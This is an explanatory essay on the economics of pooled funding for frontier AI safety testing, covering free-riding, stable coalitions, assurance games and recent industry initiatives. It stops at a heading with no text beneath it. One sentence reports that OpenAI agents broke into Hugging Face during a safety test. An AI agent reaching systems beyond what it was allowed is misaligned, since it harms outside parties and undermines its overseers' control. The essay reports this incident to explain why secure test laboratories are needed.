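# Why joint funding of AI safety testing holds together or breaks down

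## What AI developers would pay for together, and what stable funding means

Safety evaluations test AI models for dangerous abilities and tendencies. An evaluation may measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it tends to deceive the people who operate it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, run many of these evaluations on their own models. Government institutes and independent organisations run others, usually on terms they negotiate with one developer at a time.

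Developers could also pay for some of this work together through a funding pool, a single budget that several parties pay into. The pool would pay for shared evaluation infrastructure, meaning test suites, secure laboratories, computing power and staff that serve several developers. But the members would be competitors, and any of them could withdraw unless an outside authority required them to stay. A firm could withdraw openly by leaving, or quietly by paying late, paying less, or holding back staff and access to its models.

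There are two main explanations for why a firm would stop paying into the pool. It may expect to benefit from the tests while its rivals cover the cost, or it may be willing to pay its share but doubt that the others will keep paying theirs. The difference matters to anyone writing the pool's rules, because a guarantee that the other members will stay reassures a doubtful firm but gives a firm that hopes to save its dues one more reason to leave. Which explanation is better depends largely on what the money buys.

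### What a safety evaluation needs

An evaluation starts from a test suite, which is a set of tasks and a method for scoring what the model does. Suites become outdated when newer models reach the top score or when the tasks end up in training data. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggested that a common testing body should update its evaluations, perhaps every quarter at first, and drop outdated ones. Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and was its chief executive when he published the essay. He stopped running Google's AI efforts in August and is now the laboratory's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

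The tests also have to run somewhere safe. During one safety test in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of open-source code, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (李, 2026, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). A secure laboratory is meant to keep the model from reaching outside systems. It must also stop outsiders from accessing the model or reading the results, since a detailed record of how a model helped to design a pathogen is itself dangerous.

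Hassabis writes that funding would have to be "substantial" to attract first-rate technical staff and provide the computing resources for large-scale testing. The staff have to include people who know the dangers, such as biologists and security researchers, as well as people who know the models. For areas that touch national security, he would have the testing body work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories.

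The last input is access to the model, which money alone cannot buy because only the developer can supply an unreleased model and decide how early to do so. Hassabis proposes that developers hand models over for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. A member that pays its dues in full but delivers its model two days before launch has partly withdrawn.

Much of the cost is fixed. A laboratory needs its isolated network, guards and core staff whether it tests one model a year or ten. Specialists take a long time to write a good test of biological knowledge, but running it again takes only computing power and the hours of the people who supervise it. Suppose a facility costs *F* a year to keep open plus *v* for each model it tests, and *n* firms have one model each. If every firm builds its own facility, together they pay *n*(*F* + *v*). If they share one, they pay *F* +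 *nv*, which saves (*n* − 1)*F*. Computing power belongs mostly to *v*, so if test runs become longer and more expensive, the cost argument for sharing would weaken, though not the case for sharing test suites and specialists.

Sharing also reduces the number of agreements to negotiate. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) made this their central argument for a consortium of developers and outside evaluators in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. Five developers and six evaluators, for example, would need 30 one-to-one agreements, but only 11 if each dealt with a single intermediary. Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed six publicly known outside evaluators in September 2023, and argued that these organisations appeared to work only on the most extreme risks and to neglect other large-scale harms. An evaluator that depends on separate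 deals has little reason to fill such gaps. A common budget could pay for that work if the members agreed that the gaps mattered.

### Which benefits reach firms that do not pay

Shared evaluation infrastructure includes both what economists call public goods and club goods. A public good benefits even people who did not pay for it, and one person's use leaves as much for the next. A club good also serves many users at once, but its operator can exclude those who do not pay.

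| Component | Who can benefit | Type of good |
|---|---|---|
| Published test or specification | Anyone who reads it | Public |
| Unpublished test suite | Firms whose models the operator agrees to test | Club |
| Laboratory time and staff | Firms to which the operator gives a slot | Club, until the laboratory is full |
| Certificate | Firms that the body agrees to certify | Club |
| Public confidence in AI developers | Every developer, including those that never paid | Public |

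The clearest public goods are documents. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, an organisation called Appia will develop open specifications that turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI systems. OpenAI expects this to produce evidence that others can reuse when different organisations build the model, the infrastructure and the application. A developer that contributes nothing to Appia will be able to follow an open specification as easily as one that contributes.

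Tests are a less simple case, because publishing them can make them less useful. Once a test is public, a developer can train a model on it, deliberately or not, and a high score is then no longer good evidence of how the model would behave on unfamiliar tasks. For this reason, Hassabis wants the testing body eventually to write "held-out" tests, which developers do not see beforehand. Keeping tests secret also helps the body raise money, because firms cannot run the tests themselves and the body can refuse to test the models of firms that do not pay. Whether it should refuse is less clear, since the model of a firm that has stopped paying may be as dangerous as any other.

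Laboratory time is a club good only while the laboratory has spare capacity. A laboratory that can examine two models at once, with each review taking 30 days, can complete about 24 reviews a year. That is ample for a handful of developers if their releases are spread evenly. But if three of them plan to release in the same month, they have to compete for laboratory time and one has to wait. When developers are racing each other to market, a month's delay may cost far more than the dues.

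A certificate is a club good only if the body that issues it makes payment a condition. Hassabis expects the designation "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige, and he would open it to any organisation whose models meet the body's benchmarks. On those terms, a firm with capable enough models could hold the label without ever paying.

Public confidence is the one benefit that a facility's operator cannot restrict to the developers that pay. If one developer's model caused a serious accident, customers and legislators would probably lose trust in the others as well, so a facility that prevented the accident would protect all of them. A firm that stops paying keeps this protection as long as the facility keeps working. The same evaluation can therefore produce both kinds of good, because the detailed findings help the developer whose model was tested, and knowing that someone competent examined the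 model reassures everyone else.

### Joint funding from 2023 to 2026

Frontier developers have already pooled money for safety testing on a small scale. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched the AI Safety Fund. The four companies and four philanthropic donors made initial commitments of more than $10 million. The donors were Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation. The Forum's launch notice, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, gives the total but not each party's share. The Fund was mainly meant to support new evaluations and techniques for red teaming, which means probing a system in a structured way for harmful capabilities. Grants were to go to independent researchers at universities, research institutions and start-ups, and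 the Meridian Institute was to administer them with help from an advisory committee.

In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it would close. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the Forum has managed the Fund directly since then. The Fund has made two rounds of grants, and the Forum intends to spend its remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety and security research.

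The Fund is evidence that competitors will pay jointly for something close to a public good, at least when the sums are modest and philanthropists share the cost. It is much weaker evidence that they would keep paying. In 2023 the Forum described an initial commitment, not annual dues, and it still gives the Fund's size as $10 million or more. A company that has made a single contribution has no later instalment to withhold. The Fund also paid for research rather than a standing facility, so a pause between rounds of grants did not leave a laboratory without staff. The closure of the Meridian Institute points to a risk unrelated to the members' motives, which is that the organisation running a pool may fail before its funders withdraw.

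Hassabis's proposal was far more ambitious. He called on the United States to establish a standards body for frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of US brokerage firms. Most of the money would likely come from industry. The body would use regularly revised benchmarks to decide which models counted as frontier. It would write the assessment protocols and test models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for attempts to deceive or get around safeguards. At first it would consult the developers on its tests, and later it would build the technical capacity to write its own. Once the protocol had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US market.

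Demis Hassabis described a board with an independent majority in the interview that accompanied his essay, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, and hoped to see the body at work before the end of the year. He also said that the heads of the other major laboratories agreed with him at a high level. That agreement leaves the harder question of funding open, because the essay contains no budget, no formula for dividing the bill and no provision for a developer that joins, pays for a year and then stops. In the voluntary phase, before any legal requirement, the body would depend entirely on the developers' willingness to continue.

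A plan without the government soon overtook this one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

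Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight. That idea stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to the summary of the report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). 李 adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government went any further.

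The Authority's cost would depend on whether it tested models itself, which its working group was still debating in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. Its agreed tasks were to support outside organisations that test models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, define how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, and set qualifications for independent auditors. These tasks would mainly require committees and a modest staff, and much of the output would be documents that anyone could follow. But some members of the working group thought that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's testing office, lacked the resources to examine frontier models thoroughly. If the Authority took on testing as well, it would need laboratories, computing power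 and a much larger budget. It could also withhold testing from firms that did not pay.

李 reports that the companies had also not decided who could join or on what terms, and that they did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models. There were worries that the body could become a barrier to competitors. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical, and remarked that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation to answer public concern. By 4 December 2026, the Authority was still a plan with three likely payers, and no reliable report of a launch, a budget or a scale of dues had appeared.

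### Separate purchase under the White House Accord

Each developer can buy its own outside scrutiny without pooling resources with the others. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 takes this approach. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The companies agreed to introduce internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the auditor's findings, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally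 binding".

The signatories agreed to deadlines when they met administration officials on 3 December. According to the White House statement carried by CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committees meet by the same date.

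Companies that buy audits separately give up some of the saving that a pool offers. Six companies that each pay for a full set of tests pay the fixed cost six times. The loss may be smaller than this suggests, because an auditor with several clients can spread its own fixed costs over all of them and charge each one less. Buying separately also means that no company's audit depends on another company's payment. The accord can still decay as companies drop out one at a time, but if one signatory dismissed its auditor, the other five audits would continue. In a pool, the same decision would leave the shared budget short.

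The two approaches can also coexist. The accord's signatories agreed to consult regularly on common standards and best practices, according to Report's *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026). They would share the standards, which are inexpensive, and buy the audits separately. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord and are also planning the Standards Authority, which would, among other tasks, define who is qualified to audit. But if the Authority opens in early 2027, the signatories will already have chosen their first auditors without its guidance.

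### Five firms and one facility

To see what happens to a shared fund when someone stops paying, suppose five firms each pay $20 million a year for a testing facility that costs $100 million a year to run. The facility is worth $40 million a year to each firm, counting everything from laboratory time to public confidence. These figures are invented, and real developers would differ in size and in how much they had to gain.

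Each firm comes out $20 million ahead every year, and together the five receive benefits worth $200 million for $100 million. No firm would build the facility alone, because it would spend $100 million to get $40 million in benefits. Without the pool, the firms would therefore have no facility of this kind and would lose the joint surplus of $100 million a year. The earlier formula gives a larger saving when the whole cost is fixed, (5 − 1) × $100 million, or $400 million, because it compares the pool with five separate facilities that nobody would have built.

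Calling the pool stable can mean that its members stay, that the money arrives on time, or that the total remains enough for the work. The pool can be stable in one of these senses but not another.

The facility can keep its full budget even when its membership changes. If one firm leaves and the other four raise their dues to $25 million each, the budget is still $100 million and the tests continue. Each remaining firm still has a net gain of $15 million. A headline about the departure would overstate the damage.

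Late payment is harder to see from outside. Suppose all five firms remain members, but one pays six months late. The facility begins the year with $80 million in hand and still has to pay salaries and computing contracts. If it cannot borrow, it has to postpone tests or let specialists go. If a team finds other jobs in March and a model is released in April, the payment in July comes too late to keep the team or to test the model before release.

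The total may also fall short even when every member pays in full and on time. If newer models need longer tests and the facility's costs rise to $130 million, five members paying $20 million each will leave a gap of $30 million. The managers then have to test fewer models or look for fewer dangers. The pool can keep all its members and clean accounts for years while doing less of the work it was set up to do. This third test, whether the money covers the work, matters most for public safety, and a membership list doesn't show whether a pool passes it.

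Game theorists use a narrower idea, equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. If the other four firms pay nothing, a firm that contributes $20 million toward a $100 million facility loses its money and the facility doesn't open, so all five firms paying nothing is also an equilibrium.

It is also an equilibrium for all five firms to pay if a firm that stopped would lose at least $20 million of its $40 million benefit, since stopping would save it $20 million in dues. If it would lose less than that, it would do better to stop. A firm that stopped could lose the benefit because the operator shut it out of the laboratory and refused it a certificate, or because the missing $20 million forced the facility to cut back or close. A firm that expects neither to happen has reason to stop, because it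 expects to save its dues and still keep most of the benefit.

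## Free-riding: benefiting from tests that others pay for

Free-riding means benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it. Economists usually study it with the linear public-goods game. Applying it to the five-firm facility means assuming that nobody can shut out a firm that doesn't pay, and that the facility shrinks in proportion to its budget instead of closing when money runs short. Each $20 million then buys the same amount of testing, worth $8 million to each of the five firms.

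If all five firms pay, each nets $20 million. A firm that stops paying while the other four continue receives 4 × $8 million, or $32 million, so it is $12 million better off. It would gain the same $12 million by stopping however many of the others paid, because its dues cost it $20 million and bring it back only $8 million. Each firm therefore does best by not paying. But if all five stop paying, the facility has no budget and each firm nets nothing instead of $20 million.

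More generally, suppose that *n* firms can each pay an amount *c*, and that each payment gives every firm a benefit *b*. The firms face this problem whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*, because each payment then costs more than the payer gets back but less than the group gains. In the example, 8 < 20 < 40. Experimenters often use the ratio *b*/*c*, called the "marginal per capita return", which is what a contributor gets back from each dollar it gives, here 40 cents. If the return were above a dollar, every firm would pay on its own. If it were below 20 cents, the five firms together would get back less than they put in, so the facility would not be worth building.

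This is a prisoner's dilemma with five players. Each does best by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) describes the same game for any number of countries. A country that cooperates gets −*c* + *dz* and a country that doesn't gets *bz*, where *z* is the number that cooperate. In the five-firm example, *b* and *d* are both 8. Barrett also allowed *d* to be larger than *b*, so that cooperating countries gain more from each other's efforts than outsiders do.

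Barrett wrote about treaties because no court can make a country join one, and he cautioned against applying the results to firms without further thought. Where the law lets firms cooperate, they can sign a contract that a court will enforce, so a firm that has signed for five years of dues can't simply stop paying in the second year. The game still applies before a firm signs and when the contract comes up for renewal. It also applies to anything a contract can't easily specify, such as whether a firm lends the facility its best staff.

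### How many firms would keep paying

The prediction that nobody pays assumes that each firm decides alone. Members of a pool would meet and decide together, so we can assume instead that they choose as a group whether to run the facility, and that firms outside the pool benefit from whatever the members provide.

| Firms paying | Budget | Each payer nets | Each non-payer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
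| 5 | $100 million | $20 million | (none) |
| 4 | $80 million | $12 million | $32 million |
| 3 | $60 million | $4 million | $24 million |
| 2 | $40 million | −$4 million | $16 million |

Two firms would not run the facility, since each would pay $20 million for $16 million in benefits. Three would, because each would get $24 million in benefits for the same payment, a net gain of $4 million. A fourth firm gets the same $24 million in benefits without paying. If it joined, its benefits would rise to $32 million, but it would keep only $12 million after paying its $20 million, so it stays out. None of the three members wants to leave, because the other two would close the facility and the firm that left would lose its $4 million gain.

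Three payers therefore form a stable coalition, a group that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A group of four is unstable because leaving would raise a member's benefit from $12 million to $24 million. In a group of five, leaving would raise it from $20 million to $32 million. If another firm then left too, the first firm's benefit would fall to $24 million, so even a member that foresaw this would gain by leaving.

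When three of the five firms pay, the facility has 60 percent of its full budget, and the five firms share a surplus of $60 million instead of $100 million. The two firms that pay nothing receive $48 million of the $60 million. Every firm would like to be one of those two, and the calculation does not show which ones will be. It is also stable for no firm to pay, because one firm paying alone could not make the facility worth running.

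The test for a stable coalition comes from research on price-fixing. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) describes an industry of identical firms in which some form a cartel and restrict their output to keep the price up, while the rest sell as much as they like at that price. When the cartel has *k* members, each member makes a profit of π*d*(*k*) and each outsider makes π*c*(*k*). The cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, so π*c*(*k* − 1) ≤ π*d*(*k*), and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining, so π*d*(*k* + 1) ≤ π*c*(*k*). For three firms and a testing facility, both conditions hold (0 ≤ 4 and 12 ≤ 24).

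d'Aspremont and colleagues showed that outsiders always earn more than members. They quote the economist George Stigler, who observed in 1950 that the promoter of a merger gets "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". Yet they also proved that a stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite. The proof starts with one firm and adds another whenever an outsider would gain by joining, until no outsider would gain or none is left. The result fails if the industry consists of infinitely many tiny firms, since one departure then has no effect on the price and every member is free to go. What holds a group together is the damage that a single departure does to the firm that leaves.

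In the worked example, the stable cartel has three members in any industry of four or more firms. The testing facility also ends up with three payers, which is a coincidence, but in both cases the number does not grow with the industry. If twenty developers each gained $8 million from every payment, still only three would pay.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how much treaties can achieve when no third party can enforce them. He used two models, one in which countries choose once whether to sign and one in which they meet repeatedly and can renegotiate. In both, agreements did little good when many countries shared the resource. His 1998 paper explains this by which threats members can credibly make. Four firms might warn a fifth that they will close the facility if it leaves. But once it has left, each of the four nets $12 million by keeping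 the facility open and nothing by closing it, so the fifth has no reason to believe them. When one of three firms considers leaving, the threat is believable because the other two would do better to close.

The most valuable facilities can be the hardest to fund fully. Suppose each firm's $20 million payment gave every firm only $4.5 million in benefits. All five would have to pay for the facility to be worth running, and each would net $2.5 million. If any firm left, the facility would close, so all five would stay. Now suppose each payment gave every firm $12 million. Two firms would be enough to run the facility, and the other three would let them pay. The five firms' combined net gain would be $80 million, compared with $200 million if all of them paid. Barrett found the same pattern among countries. A treaty can keep nearly all of the world's 200 or so countries cooperating fully only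 when the total gain from cooperating is small. Similarly, if every developer joins an industry body, it may be because the body asks little of them.

### What people do in experiments

Experimenters have run the linear game with real money many times. Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, surveyed the early work. In a simple version, four students receive $5 each and privately choose how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four, so each dollar returns 50 cents to the person who gave it. If players cared only about their own earnings, nobody would give anything. In practice, the four usually give between $8 and $12 of their combined $20.

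Contributions tend to fall when the same people repeat the game. R. Mark Isaac, Kenneth McCue and Charles Plott ran nine experiments, most with ten participants, who could not talk to each other and did not know which round would be the last. The groups earned about 50 percent of the most they could have earned together in the first round, and 9 percent by the fifth.

How far contributions fall depends on how much a contributor gets back. Isaac, James Walker and Susan Thomas had groups of four and ten people play ten rounds. When each token returned 0.30 to the person who gave it, average contributions fell from 43 percent of the tokens available to 17 percent. When it returned 0.75, they fell from 60 percent to 57. The return in the five-firm example is 0.40, much closer to 0.30 than to 0.75.

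James Andreoni's experiment is also the closest to the example in its group size of five and its return of 0.50. Each person had 50 tokens per round. In groups that stayed together, the average contribution fell from 24.1 tokens in the first round to 5.8 in the tenth. Other participants joined a new group after every round, and their average contribution fell more slowly, from 25.4 tokens to 12.2. If people had given early on to encourage their partners to give later, those who kept the same partners should have given more.

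*Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003) combined 27 studies covering 711 groups. Participants contributed more when their group stayed together, when they could communicate, and when each contribution returned more to the person who made it. They contributed less when they started with unequal amounts and when they had played such games before. On this evidence, frontier developers should be more willing to contribute to joint testing because they are a small, fairly constant group whose leaders talk to each other, but less willing because they are unequal in size and experienced at bargaining.

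These students had no facility to keep open, and their rounds were minutes apart. Firms pay once a quarter or once a year, through managers who must justify the expense, and their partners know who has paid. So a fall over ten rounds doesn't mean that a pool would decay over ten years. The experiments are better evidence for the narrower claims that generous contributions in the first round don't reliably predict later ones, and that a higher private return slows the decline.

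The experiments are also weak evidence about motives, because a fund can shrink in the same way for different reasons. Participants may give less because they have learned that they earn more by keeping their tokens, which would be free-riding. Or they may be willing to give but cut back because they think others are giving too little, which is much closer to the doubt that the rival explanation describes. Ledyard concluded that the experiments he surveyed could not separate learning from strategy, or show whether people were punishing each other for unfairness.

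### When a competitor's gain counts as a loss

In the game, a firm cares only about its own benefit and cost, but real competitors may also care about what their rivals gain. A rival that passes its safety tests sooner can release sooner, and a certificate that reassures the rival's customers may also draw customers away from the firm.

Suppose each firm counts every dollar of a rival's net gain as a 10-cent loss to itself. Paying dues becomes less attractive, because a $20 million payment gives each of four rivals $8 million. The firm counts that $32 million as a further loss of $3.2 million, so its gain from being the only one to stop paying rises from $12 million to $15.2 million.

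But rivalry also makes members less willing to pay for tests that benefit outsiders. When three firms pay, each nets $4 million, while the two that don't pay get $24 million each. If each firm counts every dollar another firm gains as a 10-cent loss to itself, each payer ends up $1.6 million worse off, and the three would rather close the facility. A firm in a pool of four can then no longer leave and expect the others to keep testing, so it stays, and the stable coalition grows from three to four. At 20 cents, four payers would also refuse to fund tests that benefit one outsider, so all five firms would stay in. Above 25 cents, the firms would not run the facility even if everyone paid.

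Moderate rivalry can therefore hold a pool together, but the arrangement is risky. The threat to close the facility works only if each firm judges correctly how much the others would resent paying for a free-rider. A firm that underestimates this resentment will leave, expecting to use the facility for free, and the facility will shut.

There is little evidence on how strongly competing firms feel this way. In an experiment by Tatsuyoshi Saijo and Hideki Yamaguchi, which Ledyard also describes, one version of the game returned 1.43 to a contributor for each unit given. Everyone would have earned more by giving everything, yet participants gave only about 40 percent on average. Some may have disliked enriching the others, and some may have misread the payoffs. Ledyard calls the results puzzling.

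### One firm with much more to gain

The prediction that nobody pays alone depends on the five firms in the example being equal. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson pointed out that a group may get a public good without any agreement if one member gains enough to pay for it alone.

Suppose the total benefit of each $20 million spent is still $40 million, but one large developer receives $24 million of it and the other four receive $4 million each. The large developer then gains $4 million from every $20 million it spends, whatever the others do. It would therefore pay for the whole $100 million facility and receive $120 million in benefits, while each of the others would receive $20 million and pay nothing. All five firms would net $20 million, as they did in the equal pool. Only the large developer could upset the arrangement by withdrawing, and it would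 lose its $20 million net gain if it did.

Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames tested this idea in the experiments that first drew economists to the subject. According to Ledyard, groups invested substantially more when they included a person who stood to gain more than the cost of the good. Payoffs jumped sharply once contributions reached a set total, so the experiment was not purely the linear game, but the result fits Olson's argument.

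The argument applies to AI testing only where one firm is large enough. In the example, that firm must receive more than half of the total benefit, and where three or four developers are of similar size, probably none of them does. Testing is also likely to bring diminishing returns, because the first suites would cover the most serious dangers. A large developer would then stop paying once the next $20 million returned less than $20 million to it, however much everyone else would benefit, so the facility would open but be too small. A facility with a single funder also has no other money to fall back on if that firm's finances or leadership change.

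Olson also argued that small groups cooperate more easily than large ones. Barrett proved a version of this claim for treaties, but the number of countries that counts as "small" depends on the costs and benefits, and can be less than three or as high as 200. The experimental evidence is less favorable to Olson's claim. When Isaac, Walker and Arlington Williams ran games with a return of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 people contributed more than groups of four and ten. Having only a handful of frontier developers therefore does not by itself protect a pool from free-riding.

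### How much of the benefit members can keep

So far every firm has received the full benefit whether or not it paid. But the operator of a testing facility can withhold much of what it offers, including laboratory time, unpublished tests and certificates. Suppose that members can withhold a share *s* of the benefit from firms that don't pay. A firm that leaves the pool of five then gets (1 − *s*) × $32 million. Staying gives it $20 million, so it does at least as well by staying if *s* is at least 37.5 percent.

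At that point the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm's best choice now depends on what the others do. It pays if the other four pay, but it still won't pay alone. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) describes the same change in treaties that restrict trade with countries outside them. Once enough countries have signed, the rest prefer to sign too. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in this way, and nearly every country has joined it. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no comparable way to deter free-riders.

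The number of firms that pay at the start can also matter. If members can keep 40 percent of the benefit to themselves, a firm that leaves a pool of five gets $19.2 million instead of $20 million, so all five stay. But if the pool starts with three payers, a fourth firm would get $14.4 million outside and only $12 million inside, so it has no reason to join unless the fifth joins too. Joining alone pays for the fourth firm only when members can keep half or more of the benefit. In December 2026 the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI had three likely payers. If its benefits resembled those in this invented example, it would do better to recruit the next two together than one at a time.

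No one has published an estimate of *s* for AI testing, and its value would depend on what the facility did. A facility that mostly wrote open standards and raised public confidence would keep little of the benefit for its members, so the free-riding model would describe it well. One that ran scarce secure laboratories and issued certificates that customers demanded could keep much more.

The members must also be willing to exclude a firm that stops paying. Suppose the fifth firm stops paying and is about to release a powerful model. Testing the model may cost little and may prevent an accident that would damage all five firms. If so, the other four gain by testing it for free, and the fifth firm knows this, so a threat to refuse is no more believable than the threat to close the facility. Refusing a certificate is easier, because the members lose nothing by it. Refusing laboratory time falls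 in between, because the members lose little by giving away a slot until the laboratory is full.

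## Assurance: paying only if enough others pay

In the free-riding game, the testing facility shrinks in proportion to its budget. Some facilities can't, because a laboratory with only four-fifths of the equipment needed to isolate it from outside networks is not secure. Suppose instead that the facility is worth $40 million a year to each of the five firms if its funding reaches a threshold, and worth nothing if it doesn't. Each firm still decides whether to pay $20 million, and money beyond the threshold adds no value.

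A firm's best choice now depends on the threshold and how many others pay. The table shows one firm's net gain in millions of dollars.

| Other firms paying | Pays, threshold $100m | Doesn't pay, threshold $100m | Pays, threshold $80m | Doesn't pay, threshold $80m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | −20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 or fewer | −20 | 0 | −20 | 0 |

### When every payment counts

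With a threshold of $100 million, no firm can free-ride, because the facility opens only if all five pay their $20 million. If four firms pay, the fifth gains $20 million by paying too. If any firm holds back, those that pay lose their money. All five paying is therefore an equilibrium, and so is nobody paying. Economists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each party prefers to contribute if enough others do, but not otherwise.

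Let *p* be the chance that all four other firms pay. A firm that pays has an expected payoff of 40*p* − 20, and a firm that doesn't pay gets nothing, so paying is worthwhile if *p* is above one half. If the four decide independently and each pays with probability *q*, then *p* = *q*⁴, and *q* has to be above about 84 percent. A firm that was 80 percent sure that each rival would pay would put the chance of a full budget at only 41 percent, so it wouldn't pay.

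The more firms there are, the more confident each must be that any given partner will pay. For *n* firms with dues *c* and benefit *V*, the required confidence is (*c*/*V*) to the power 1/(*n* − 1). If dues stay at half the benefit, a firm needs 50 percent confidence in a single partner but 93 percent in each of nine.

Real developers would probably not decide independently, since they follow the same news and watch each other. If all four others would pay with a government endorsement of the facility and refuse without one, a firm that thought an endorsement 60 percent likely would also put the chance of all four paying at 60 percent, and it would pay. A public event that influences every firm at once may therefore help a pool more than private assurances from each member.

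*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) describes a town that must build a dike against a flood. Nobody in the town would knowingly free-ride, but nobody knows this about the others. A townsman who expects the others to stay at home will stay at home too, because work on a dike that is too low is wasted. A developer that sincerely wanted joint testing could decline to pay for the same reason.

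### When the pool can spare one firm

With a threshold of $80 million, four payments are enough to keep the facility open. If four firms pay, none of them gains by stopping, because the facility would close, and the fifth gets $40 million without paying. There are five such equilibria, one for each possible free-rider. Nobody paying is also an equilibrium, but all five paying is not, because any one firm could keep its dues and the facility would stay open.

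In the same pool, a firm may now free-ride because it expects all four others to pay, or keep its money out of doubt because it expects no more than two of them to pay.

Paying makes sense for a firm only if the chance that exactly three others pay is above one half. If the firm thinks each of its four rivals will pay with probability *q*, independently of the others, that chance is 4*q*³(1 − *q*), which never rises above about 42 percent, so the firm will not pay whatever the value of *q*. The firms can avoid this only by agreeing beforehand which of them is exempt. A lower threshold makes the facility cheaper but can make the agreement harder to reach.

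### Why groups settle for the safe choice

When a game has two equilibria, one may be better for everyone and the other safer for a player who is unsure what the others will do. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called the safer one "risk-dominant". In a symmetric two-player game, a choice is risk-dominant if it does better against a partner who is equally likely to make either choice. If two firms split a $40 million facility on the same terms, paying and not paying would do equally well by this test.

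With five firms, the same test makes paying look much worse. If each of the other four is as likely to pay as not, the chance that all four pay is one in 16, so a firm that pays $20 million can expect only $2.5 million in benefits.

The best-known experiment on this problem is reported in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, and described here from Crawford (1991), *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. Crawford traces the game back to Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them help, but can each catch rabbits alone. In groups of 14 to 16, students each chose an effort level from one to seven without talking. Each student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone in the group chose, minus 10 cents times their own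 number. Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose seven and 70 cents if everyone chose one, but a student who chose seven while somebody else chose one earned 10 cents.

If we consider only those two extremes, choosing seven is worthwhile when the chance that all the others choose it is above one half, as in the $100 million case. But with 13 to 15 others, a student must be about 95 percent confident that each of them will choose seven to reach that threshold.

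The students' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72 percent of them had dropped to the lowest level. The experimenters then made effort free, so that choosing the highest level, seven, carried no risk. 84 percent chose it immediately, and 96 percent did by the fifth round. When the cost of effort returned, 84 percent dropped to the lowest level within five rounds. Students who played in fixed pairs (in one case, a group of three) did far better, and 90 percent reached the highest level within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, there was no clear trend.

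A pool of five firms falls between these cases, and unlike the students, its members could talk to each other. The experiment supports the prediction that full participation is more fragile in larger groups, but it doesn't show how five firms with legal advice and a shared schedule would behave.

In a related experiment by the same team, groups of nine earned more when the middle choice was higher, so one low choice could not reduce everyone's earnings by itself. With few exceptions, these groups settled within ten rounds on the middle choice from their first round. If a facility can survive one missing payment, its first year may therefore influence what members expect of each other for a long time.

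### A refund if the money falls short

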